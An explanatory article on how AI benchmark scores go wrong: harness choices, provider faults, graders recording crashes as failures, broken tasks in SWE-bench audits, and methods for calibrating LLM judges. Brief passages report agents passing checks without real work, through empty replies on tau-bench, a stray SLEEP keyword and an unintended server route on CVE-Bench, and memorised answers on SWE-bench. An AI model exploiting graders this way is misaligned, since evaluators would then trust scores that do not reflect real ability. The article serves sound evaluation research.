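A harness can move a score much further than a memory limit can. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools. The model's developer reported 57.6% with a different harness, Agentless. Other details of the two runs may have differed too, but a harness can clearly lower scores. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools the harness offered, and each such failure counted as a failed task.

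More capable models are also affected. Epoch AI later found that scores on the same benchmark differed between harnesses by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026 it upgraded its own harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph. Combining the old and new results would show a jump in apparent ability that came from the evaluator's software.

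The wording of a prompt can make little difference on a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with a single setup varied just as much.

Providers can introduce faults that are harder to see than the rejected and empty replies described earlier. The larger gpt-oss model has three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it works through a problem before answering. Epoch AI sent requests to Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many providers. The effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Each score was believable by itself, so the fault was visible only because Epoch AI had varied a setting that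 should change the result. This makes the comparison a useful positive control for the connection.

Epoch AI also found that providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Bugs are therefore most common just after a release, when people most want a score. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own service as the reference. An evaluator can first try to reproduce a known score there, then check whether another provider gives the same result. However, evaluators with private benchmarks may not want to send their questions to the developer.

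Two harnesses can both work as intended and still give very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's organisers published the model's scores under two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

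| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The harness also changes how much effort seems to matter. It seems to matter a great deal under the Standard harness, although the model did better with no effort than with a little. It hardly seems to matter under the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for improvement.

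ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its provider's own features. Neither score is a measurement failure, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is an error. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including the outlet's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead is large either way, but the popular comparison overstated it by 37 points.

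### Errors stored as zeros

Once the model has answered, the pipeline still has to extract the answer and run the grader, and either step can crash. In the flight-booking test that Liu reanalysed, a grader that never started left zeros that looked like failures. Some software records grading errors as failures by design. One example is the code library that Thinking Machines publishes for Tinker, its service for training language models. The page for one error type, *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*, covers cases in which the grader cannot produce a score, such as an unreadable reply from an automated judge, a crash of the machine that runs the tests, or an answer in an unexpected format. In all of these cases, the library scores the example as a failure, with a reward of 0.

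The library does keep the cause in a separate error field, so a team can tell a crash from a wrong answer by checking that field, but not from the average alone. In an invented example, a model produces 400 outputs, of which 258 pass, 110 fail and 32 crash the grader. The score is 64.5% if the crashes are stored as zeros and 70.1% if they are excluded. If all 32 of those outputs were good, the score would be 72.5%.

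Leaving the crashes out is not always right either, because the model's own program may have caused them. A program that never finishes or fills the memory can crash the machine that tests it. Excluding every crash would then hide some of the model's failures and inflate its score.

La, Jo and colleagues (2026) treat errors differently depending on their cause in *GameEngineBench*, a benchmark of 110 programming tasks in Unreal Engine 5, which is a toolkit for making video games. Crashes, missing results and timeouts during grading count as failures. When an infrastructure fault or a provider's usage limit cut an attempt short, they reran it under a fixed policy. The fixed policy matters because a team that decides case by case may be more likely to look for infrastructure faults when a result is disappointing.

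A positive control can expose a crashing grader, because the known good output will score zero. But a grader may crash only on long or unusual outputs, so a short, ordinary control could pass even though the grader crashes on real outputs. The simplest protection is to print the number of entries in the error field beside the score.

### What OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks

A test suite can run without errors and still give the wrong result. SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects, pairing each bug report with the tests that programmers added when they fixed the bug. They wrote those tests to check their own fix, so another correct fix may fail them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this fault by having three experts review each candidate, which produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

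SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that require details of one particular solution. In a task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The bug report does not mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the tests cover all three of the separate problems that the original fix dealt with, but the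 description covers only one.

If 59.4% of the 138 tasks are faulty, that is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the other 362. The year before, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. They had examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. The two reviews did not cover the same tasks, but the difference between 35% and 59% suggests that careful reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a faulty task.

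Faulty tests would normally lower every model's score, but on SWE-bench Verified they could also favour a model that had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. A pass on such a task may reflect the model's training data more than its skill.

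OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. In July 2026, it also audited SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

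OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

The faults fell into four main types:

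- tests that enforce details the prompt never specified
- prompts that leave out requirements which the hidden tests check
- tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete solution passes
- prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour

The two reviews often differed on the type of fault. The engineers' categories overlapped with those of the agent review in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often chose several types for one task. The reviews differed most on tests that cover too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent review.

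Models can pass some broken tasks. At a pass rate of 80.3%, a model passes about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must be on broken tasks. With the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests let through, and others may be lucky guesses at an unstated requirement. A corrected score therefore shouldn't assume that the model failed every broken task.

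The audit reviewed only the flagged tasks in depth, so nobody knows how many broken tasks the filter missed. If one in ten of the other 445 were broken, the overall share of broken tasks would rise by about 6 percentage points. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A test that wrongly passes bad work leaves no failure to examine, so the filter may have missed more faults of that type than of the others.

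The reviews also had no negative control. If OpenAI had mixed some unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones, it could have measured how often reviewers call a sound task broken. Both reviews covered the same preselected tasks, so their similar totals don't show how often this happens.

OpenAI also benefits from finding the benchmark at fault, because its models' failures then look less serious. There is some evidence against bias. The company had to retract its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, and the engineers, who relied less on OpenAI's software, found more broken tasks than the agent review did. An outside group could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of all 731 tasks.

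METR checked the older benchmark, SWE-bench, for false passes in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers of three of its projects, which cover 95 of the 500 tasks, reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and said they would not accept many of them into their software. A maintainer may reject working code because of its style, so a rejection does not always mean that the tests were wrong. But the review shows that a pass on SWE-bench is weaker evidence of usable code than it may seem.

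### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues found similar faults across a wider range of benchmarks. They drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two conditions for a trustworthy score. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

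Their best-known example comes from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. The grader checks the database, so an agent that sends empty replies passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

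The grader gives silence the same score as a reasoned refusal of an impossible request, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The impossible requests are still good tasks, since a real airline needs an agent that will refuse them. A benchmark could fix the grading by also checking whether the agent looked up the booking and explained the rule.

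An agent that does nothing is a negative control that a team can run on any benchmark in minutes. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply exposes a different fault. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only checks whether the reply contains a piece of text from the database, so this agent passes those too and scores 40% without doing any useful work.

Neither control would have caught the fault in KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader compares each program with a correct one on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in the inputs, not their shape or layout in memory. It therefore passed programs that work for only one input shape, though it would have failed a program that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the grader overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

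The checklist has already led to the repair of one benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack uses the command SLEEP to make the database pause, and the grader checked the database's log for that word. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused, and this overstated performance by 32.5%. In another kind of attack, agents kept passing during trial runs, which made Zhu and colleagues suspicious. They found that the agents could reach the target server without going through the website they were supposed to attack. After the researchers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

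Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, still lists the 38% τ-bench result among the documented failures of agent benchmarks. The figure comes from the version that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025, so applying it to a later version would require running the empty agent again.

### Testing the tests

Newer benchmarks have begun to include such controls from the start. A team can check a test suite with several kinds of cases whose correct result is already known, but each kind leaves some faults undetected.

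| Known case | Should | Exposes | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | pass | a broken environment, or tests that nobody can pass | tests that only the reference can pass |
| A correct solution written independently | pass | tests that insist on one way of doing the task | tests that check too little |
| Empty or unfinished work | fail | tests that reward doing nothing | tests that accept plausible but wrong work |
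| The reference with one planted error | fail | missing or weak checks | mistakes unlike the planted ones |

The first row shows how SWE-bench Verified could contain so many faulty tasks. The reference solution, which is the original programmers' fix in pylint, passes because it defines get_annotation. Rerunning it would never have revealed that other correct solutions fail.

La and colleagues used most of these controls for GameEngineBench. To make a task, they removed one feature from a working game project and wrote hidden tests for that feature. The reference solution had to pass all the tests, and the project without the feature had to fail them because the feature was missing. If the tests failed because of a configuration error, they would fail on good work too, so the negative control would not show whether they can detect the missing feature.

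In the final version, the reference solutions passed in all 220 runs, two for each task. This count includes two reruns by La and colleagues on an idle machine, after the first attempts failed a test sensitive to machine load. Regrading all 1,210 of the AI agents' submissions gave the same verdict every time.

To find out what the tests could miss, La and colleagues used *mutants*, copies of the reference solution, each with one deliberate fault. They made 567 mutants for 72 of the 110 tasks, and the tests rejected 550 of them, or 97.0%. But they had already used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests, so they describe the rate as an upper bound for new bugs. The rate also doesn't directly measure the tests for the other 38 tasks, which had no mutants.

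The tests missed 17 mutants. In three cases no test ran the faulty code, and in one the tests could not reliably create the conditions that would reveal the fault. In the other 13, the tests ran the faulty code but did not check its effect closely enough. One mutant, for example, made a timer fire only once, so computer-controlled players stopped appearing after the first wave. The test checked only that the timer was running just after the match began.

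Some faults can be caught only by a particular kind of test. In an online game, a central server keeps the true state and sends it to each player's machine. La and colleagues planted 67 errors in this exchange, and the tests rejected 65. For 51 of them, only the tests that checked a second player's copy of the game failed. Without those tests, the suite would still have passed every reference solution and rejected most of the other planted errors.

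Mutants are only a stand-in for agents' mistakes, so La and colleagues also examined the agents' submissions. Of the 493 that passed all the simpler tests, 209 (42%) failed when the tests ran the full game. That rate is high partly because some tasks have few simple tests. It was 26% on tasks whose tests also check components together in a simplified game world. Without the full-game tests, the agents' scores would have been 13 to 21 points higher, and their ranking would have changed.

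Two experts reviewed 195 of the benchmark's graded submissions against the written requirements. They initially disagreed on 3 of the 30 that both examined, because the task description was ambiguous or the behaviour was hard to interpret. After discussion, they upheld every verdict. The benchmark did not use independently written reference solutions, which would have tested directly whether the grading was too strict.

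## Measuring the errors of an automated judge

A programmer can usually fix a faulty test once a control has exposed it, but an automated judge is harder to fix because its mistakes are scattered over many outputs and no particular line of code causes them. A team that relies on a judge needs to know how often it passes bad work, how often it fails good work, and whether those rates are the same for every model it scores. *Calibrating* a judge means measuring these rates on outputs whose correct scores are known. Running the judge twice can't replace calibration, because it can make the same mistake both times.

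### Comparing a judge with people

The usual method is to draw a sample of real outputs, have people score them, and compare their scores with the judge's. The sample should be random and come from the models under evaluation. But a random sample from a strong model contains few bad outputs. If 90% of outputs deserve a pass, a team that labels 100 will have only about ten cases for measuring specificity. The team can add more outputs that the judge failed, since bad work is more common among them, but it then has to weight the sample back to the original proportions. Otherwise the judge will seem to fail good work more often than it does.

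The people who label the outputs should not see the judge's verdicts or know which model wrote each output, because either could sway them. Some outputs also need two labellers, to show how reliable the human scores are. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had experts mark 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students. A second marker scored 50 of the answers without seeing the first marks. The two marks were the same for 82% of these answers and never differed by two points or more.

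Human labels are not always this reliable. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) asked specialists whether language models' criticisms of software design diagrams were valid. Two specialists labelled each criticism and agreed on only 65% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. Another specialist settled the disagreements, but a judge measured against such labels may appear wrong on questions that have no clear answer.

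The labels let the team draw up a *confusion table*, which counts each combination of human and judge verdicts. HumorBench, a benchmark that Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, asks models to explain cartoon captions. For each cartoon, people wrote down one to three elements that a correct explanation must mention, and GPT-4o judges whether each element is there. To calibrate this judge, experts made 300 of these decisions themselves, on explanations by three models. If each model supplied 100, the published rates for GPT-4o's own explanations fit only these counts:

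| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 69 | 4 | 73 |
| Expert fails | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree in 92 cases. That sounds impressive, but a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts in 73. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

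κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61, so kappa is about 0.80. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scored a model whose explanations were right 95% of the time, raw agreement would rise to 94%, but kappa would fall to 0.56. Sensitivity (69/73, or 95%) and specificity (23/27, or 85%) would not change. They also show which kind of mistake the judge makes, which a single agreement figure cannot.

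The direction of a judge's mistakes matters in ARE-bench, where agents carry out one step of a researcher's unfinished project and a judge marks the result against a checklist. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge on 9,874 checklist items. The judges agreed on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.72, but the Qwen judge passed more than a third (648) of the 1,764 items that the DeepSeek judge failed.

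Small error rates on single items can also produce a large error rate for the whole task. ARE-bench's main score counts a task as successful only if every item passes, and the average task has about 16 items. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of good items, independently, it would fail perfect work on a task with 16 items about 15% of the time.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Once a team knows the two error rates, it can estimate the score a perfect judge would have given. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges.

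Let θ be the true share of good outputs. The judge passes good outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and bad outputs at a rate of 1 − specificity. The observed pass rate is therefore:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

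true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, in which case no correction is possible.

For HumorBench, Narad and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 14.79% and a false negative rate of 6.51%. Here, "false positive rate" must mean the share of bad explanations that the judge passes. Some authors use the term for the share of passes that are wrong, but under that definition the judge would have passed only 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100 explanations, and Gemini scores about 80% on the benchmark. The overall rates are plain averages of the three models' rates. They can't be recalculated from counts, because the published figures for one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, don't fit any whole numbers out of 100.

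With these rates, sensitivity is 0.9349, specificity is 0.8521 and J is 0.7870. An observed score of 40% then becomes:

(0.40 + 0.8521 − 1) / 0.7870 ≈ 0.32

The correction raises an observed score of 90% to about 96%. It raises scores above about 69% and lowers scores below that, because the two kinds of error cancel out at 0.1479 / (0.1479 + 0.0651).

Narad and colleagues instead advise readers to treat HumorBench scores as an upper bound on performance, because the judge passes bad explanations more readily than it fails good ones. But this holds only when fewer than 69% of the explanations are good. A stronger model produces so many good explanations that the judge wrongly fails more of them than it wrongly passes bad ones, which makes the score too low. If 90 out of 100 explanations are good, the judge would wrongly fail about six and wrongly pass between one and two.

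Most of the leading models are in this range. OpenAI's o3 has the top score, 87.5%, which corrects to about 92%. A score of 80% corrects to 83%. The judge also scored low in the calibration sample, where it passed 77 of Gemini's 100 explanations and the experts passed 80. The upper bound is more plausible on the benchmark's hard subset, where no model exceeds 60%. A score of 60% would correct to 57% if the judge's error rates are the same on harder cartoons.

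The correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so it misclassified about 3% of dissimilar pairs as similar. If it classified 5% of a large set as similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%. Three mistakes in 94 are also compatible with a true error rate of 1% to 9%, so all of that 5% could be false positives.

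### What a small calibration sample does to the interval

A corrected score is only as certain as the error rates behind it. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n outputs. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ bad calibration cases, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ good ones. Dividing by J² makes every source of uncertainty larger when the judge is poor.

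HumorBench has 499 elements to grade. Suppose a model scores 40%, and the judge's error rates come from 60 bad and 240 good explanations (an invented split).

| What the 95% interval takes into account | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, ignoring the judge's errors | 40% | ±4 points |
| Corrected score, as if the error rates were known exactly | 32% | ±5 points |
| Corrected score, including uncertainty about the error rates | 32% | ±10 points |

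Most of the extra width comes from the 60 bad cases, because most of a low-scoring model's explanations are bad. Splitting the same 300 labels evenly between good and bad cases would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind, then using the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. For o3, the interval around the corrected 92% would run from about 87% to 98%. That barely includes the raw 87.5%, so the calibration gives little support to the claim that the raw score is an upper bound.

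Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that epidemiologists have long known a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. This is most likely when J is small or the team has few labels.

### Comparing two models with one judge

Human labels are expensive, so a team will want to calibrate its judge once and use the result for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct, not on which model wrote it or how it is written. The calibration sample can then have a different share of correct outputs from the test set.

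HumorBench gives some reason to doubt that condition. Its judge passed 10% of Gemini's bad explanations (two of 20) but almost 20% of Claude's. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, two models that are both right 40% of the time would score about 43% and 49%. Correcting both scores with the average error rates would widen this false gap from 5 points to 6.5, because the formula divides every difference by J.

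Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids this bias. If the team has labels for each model anyway, it can also use *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method starts from the human scores and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

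Suppose people label 100 outputs and pass 62, while the judge passes 70 of the same 100 and 66% of the model's other 2,000 outputs. The labelled sample was evidently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should be below 62%. With λ = 0.6, it is 62 + 0.6 × (66 − 70), or 59.6%. The judge's leniency largely cancels out because it affects both its pass rates.

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. In PPI++, the refined version that Fiedler tests, the team chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If J is near zero, so is λ, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the judge has a J of about 0.53 and gets a weight of 0.6. Its 2,000 verdicts reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to about 4, roughly as much as 45 more human labels would.

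Fiedler compared these methods by using them to estimate how much better Gemma 3 12B does than Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark on which the models' true accuracy is known. The results below are for Mistral Large, one of the two judges, in percentage points with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
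| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma 3 is better than Qwen in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction widens the gap. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibrating separately for each model with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly ranks Gemma first but estimates its lead at three times the true size, and its interval excludes the true value.

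A team that had measured J for each model beforehand would have noticed the problem in biology. Mathematics is more worrying because the same check looked acceptable there. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero. With the shared correction, Qwen still appeared clearly ahead, although the two models were practically equal. An interval that includes zero is weak evidence that two error rates are the same, especially when the interval is wide.

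Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and stating whether the models share a calibration. If J is low or differs between the models, the team should weaken its claim instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most convenient answer. The disadvantage of PPI++ is that it requires human labels for each new model's outputs. A new judge needs no new labels, because the team can run it on outputs that people have already labelled.

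The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses regression to estimate how a judge differs from people. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains how a statistical model can predict each score from who graded it and what was graded. For pass-or-fail scores from people and one judge, on outputs from models A and B, the equation could be:

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × (judge) + β₂ × (model B) + β₃ × (judge and model B)

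Each bracket is 1 if the description inside it applies and 0 if it doesn't. β₁ is the judge's leniency compared with people, β₂ is the difference between the models when people grade them, and β₃ is any extra leniency the judge shows model B. If people pass half of the outputs from either model and β₁ is 0.4, the judge passes 60% of model A's. If β₃ is also 0.4, the judge passes 69% of model B's. A team could add a term for answer length, since some judges prefer longer answers.

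The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and the ranges stay wide when there are few human grades. *Skewed Score*, the paper behind the institute's article, also uses the approach to estimate the uncertainty in agreement measures and to trace the sources of disagreement. The regression compares a judge with human graders, but it can't show which of them is right.

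### Giving judges work that is known to be bad

A random sample may contain few outputs that are wrong but look right. A team can collect or create such cases and use them as negative controls.

Lin and colleagues test the judge on every task in ARE-bench before releasing it. The judge first scores an empty delivery, which should get close to zero. It then scores a fabricated one that looks complete but has false content, which should score clearly below the work of real agents. They also give the judge the work of the agent that originally handled the researcher's request, to check whether the evidence it cites for each verdict is really there. They don't treat this work as a model answer, because later messages from the researcher often show that it fell short.

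The fabricated delivery is the harder control, but requiring it to score "clearly below" real agents sets only a relative standard. If real agents pass 90% of the items, a judge could pass half of the items in a fabricated delivery and still meet that standard. Reporting how many false items the judge passed would let readers estimate its specificity.

A test in medicine suggests that judges can fail badly on such cases. In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had doctors assess language models' reasoning about rare diseases, with clues removed from some versions of each case. They then asked four models to judge 142 outputs that the doctors had scored at 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 or more from a model counted as approval.

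| Judge | Valid scores | Bad outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 | 138 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 (88.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 (56.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 (47.9%) |

The judges' prompt contained the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis. The medical model still approved every output it validly scored. Its specificity on these outputs is zero, so J cannot be above zero and no correction could make its scores usable. GPT-4o-mini's J would be at most 0.52 even if it approved every good output.

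These are small models, and the result may not hold for larger ones. The test also has no positive controls, so approval rates alone cannot identify the best judge.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao and colleagues tested larger models as judges on answers of every quality. In addition to the 224 student answers, they had language models write 224 answers to the same problems in the style of students. Experts scored both sets using the same process. The table gives the share of answers on which each judge's mark differed from the expert mark by at least two points, which usually means the judge missed or wrongly credited a substantial step.

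| Judge | Student answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work, although the gap was small for DeepSeek-V3.2. A team that calibrated Gemini 3 Pro on model-written answers and then used it to mark students' work would get more than twice as many serious errors as it expected. The gap between students' and model-written work is further evidence against the assumption that a judge's verdict depends only on correctness. Evaluations of AI models mostly involve model-written work, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them, but even there the best judge was seriously wrong on about one answer in eight.

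When Gemini 3 Pro made serious errors, it was often too lenient. In 26 of the 64 cases that Mao and colleagues examined, the dispute was over how much to deduct for a mistake, and the judge often gave partial credit that the rubric did not allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

Delcourt and colleagues adapted the mutation testing that La and colleagues used on test suites. They used it to test judges that compare software design diagrams with written descriptions. They made 547 faulty diagrams, each with one planted defect, such as a missing class or an irrelevant attribute. They then tried three models as judges, each with two prompts, and counted how often the judge reported the defect.

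The judges detected 82.4% of the defects overall, including 97.8% of attributes that came from an unrelated subject but only 62.3% of missing attributes. An average over many easy defects can hide a serious weakness, so a team should report the rate for each type of defect.

A test that uses planted defects also gives a high score to a judge that criticises everything. GPT-5-mini found 86.6% of the planted defects and GPT-5.3-codex found 87.1%. On unaltered diagrams, however, specialists upheld only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's criticisms, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's.

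A program counted the detections by comparing the wording of each complaint with a description of the planted defect and treating a close enough match as a detection. Delcourt and colleagues calibrated the program on 209 hand-labelled judgments. It found 95% of the true detections, but 14% of the detections it reported were wrong. All 209 judgments came from GPT-5-mini, so the program may be less accurate on the wording of the other two models.

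### Whether elaborate judges do better

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested whether making an automated judge more complicated reduces its mistakes. It compared five grading methods on four benchmarks that experts had already graded, using five language models as judges.

The simplest method, giving the judge one rubric and asking for a score, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any other method. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria and having software write or optimise the prompt both did consistently worse. The software often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial validation data. Giving the judge a list of items to check may help with small models or long lists of criteria, but it had no consistent advantage.

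In several cases, the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports using a judge instead of non-experts, but calibrating the judge still requires expert labels.

A simple prompt can still be detailed. Delcourt and colleagues' more detailed prompt raised the detection rate for planted defects from 77.7% to 87.0%, and the share of valid criticisms from 26.9% to 48.6%. Both prompts were single instructions, so the gain came from clearer guidance, not a more complex setup. In CLExEval, however, the best of the four judges approved nearly half of the bad outputs even though it had a detailed rubric and the correct diagnosis.

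## Using a second measure to tell a faulty judge from a poor output

Expert labels show how often a judge is wrong, but they don't settle whether it is wrong about the outputs behind a surprising score. For many tasks, a team can also score the same outputs with software that applies a fixed rule. The software can run tests on a program, compare a booking agent's final database with the correct one, check an answer against the exact value, or time a program that is supposed to be faster. People usually call such measures objective, but the rule itself can be wrong, as the faults in SWE-bench and τ-bench showed.

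| | Objective measure passes | Objective measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | The output is probably good, unless both measures miss the same fault | The judge is too lenient, or the objective measure is too strict or broken |
| Judge fails | The judge is too strict or misread the output, or the objective measure checks too little | The output is probably bad, unless both measures demand something the task doesn't, or an earlier fault spoiled the output |

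If both measures are meant to capture the same thing and they disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong. Both can also be wrong when they agree. For example, a judge and a test suite that rely on the same mistaken reference answer will both reject correct work. Neither can detect a fault earlier in the pipeline, because both score only the output they receive. If a missing package stopped an agent from running its code, its empty report will fail both measures, but the run is still invalid.

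### What one disagreement is worth

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of a model's outputs are good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and the tests have 0.95 and 0.90. Suppose also that, among good outputs and among bad ones, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the tests' mistakes. Out of 1,000 outputs, we would then expect:

| Verdicts | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Share that are good |
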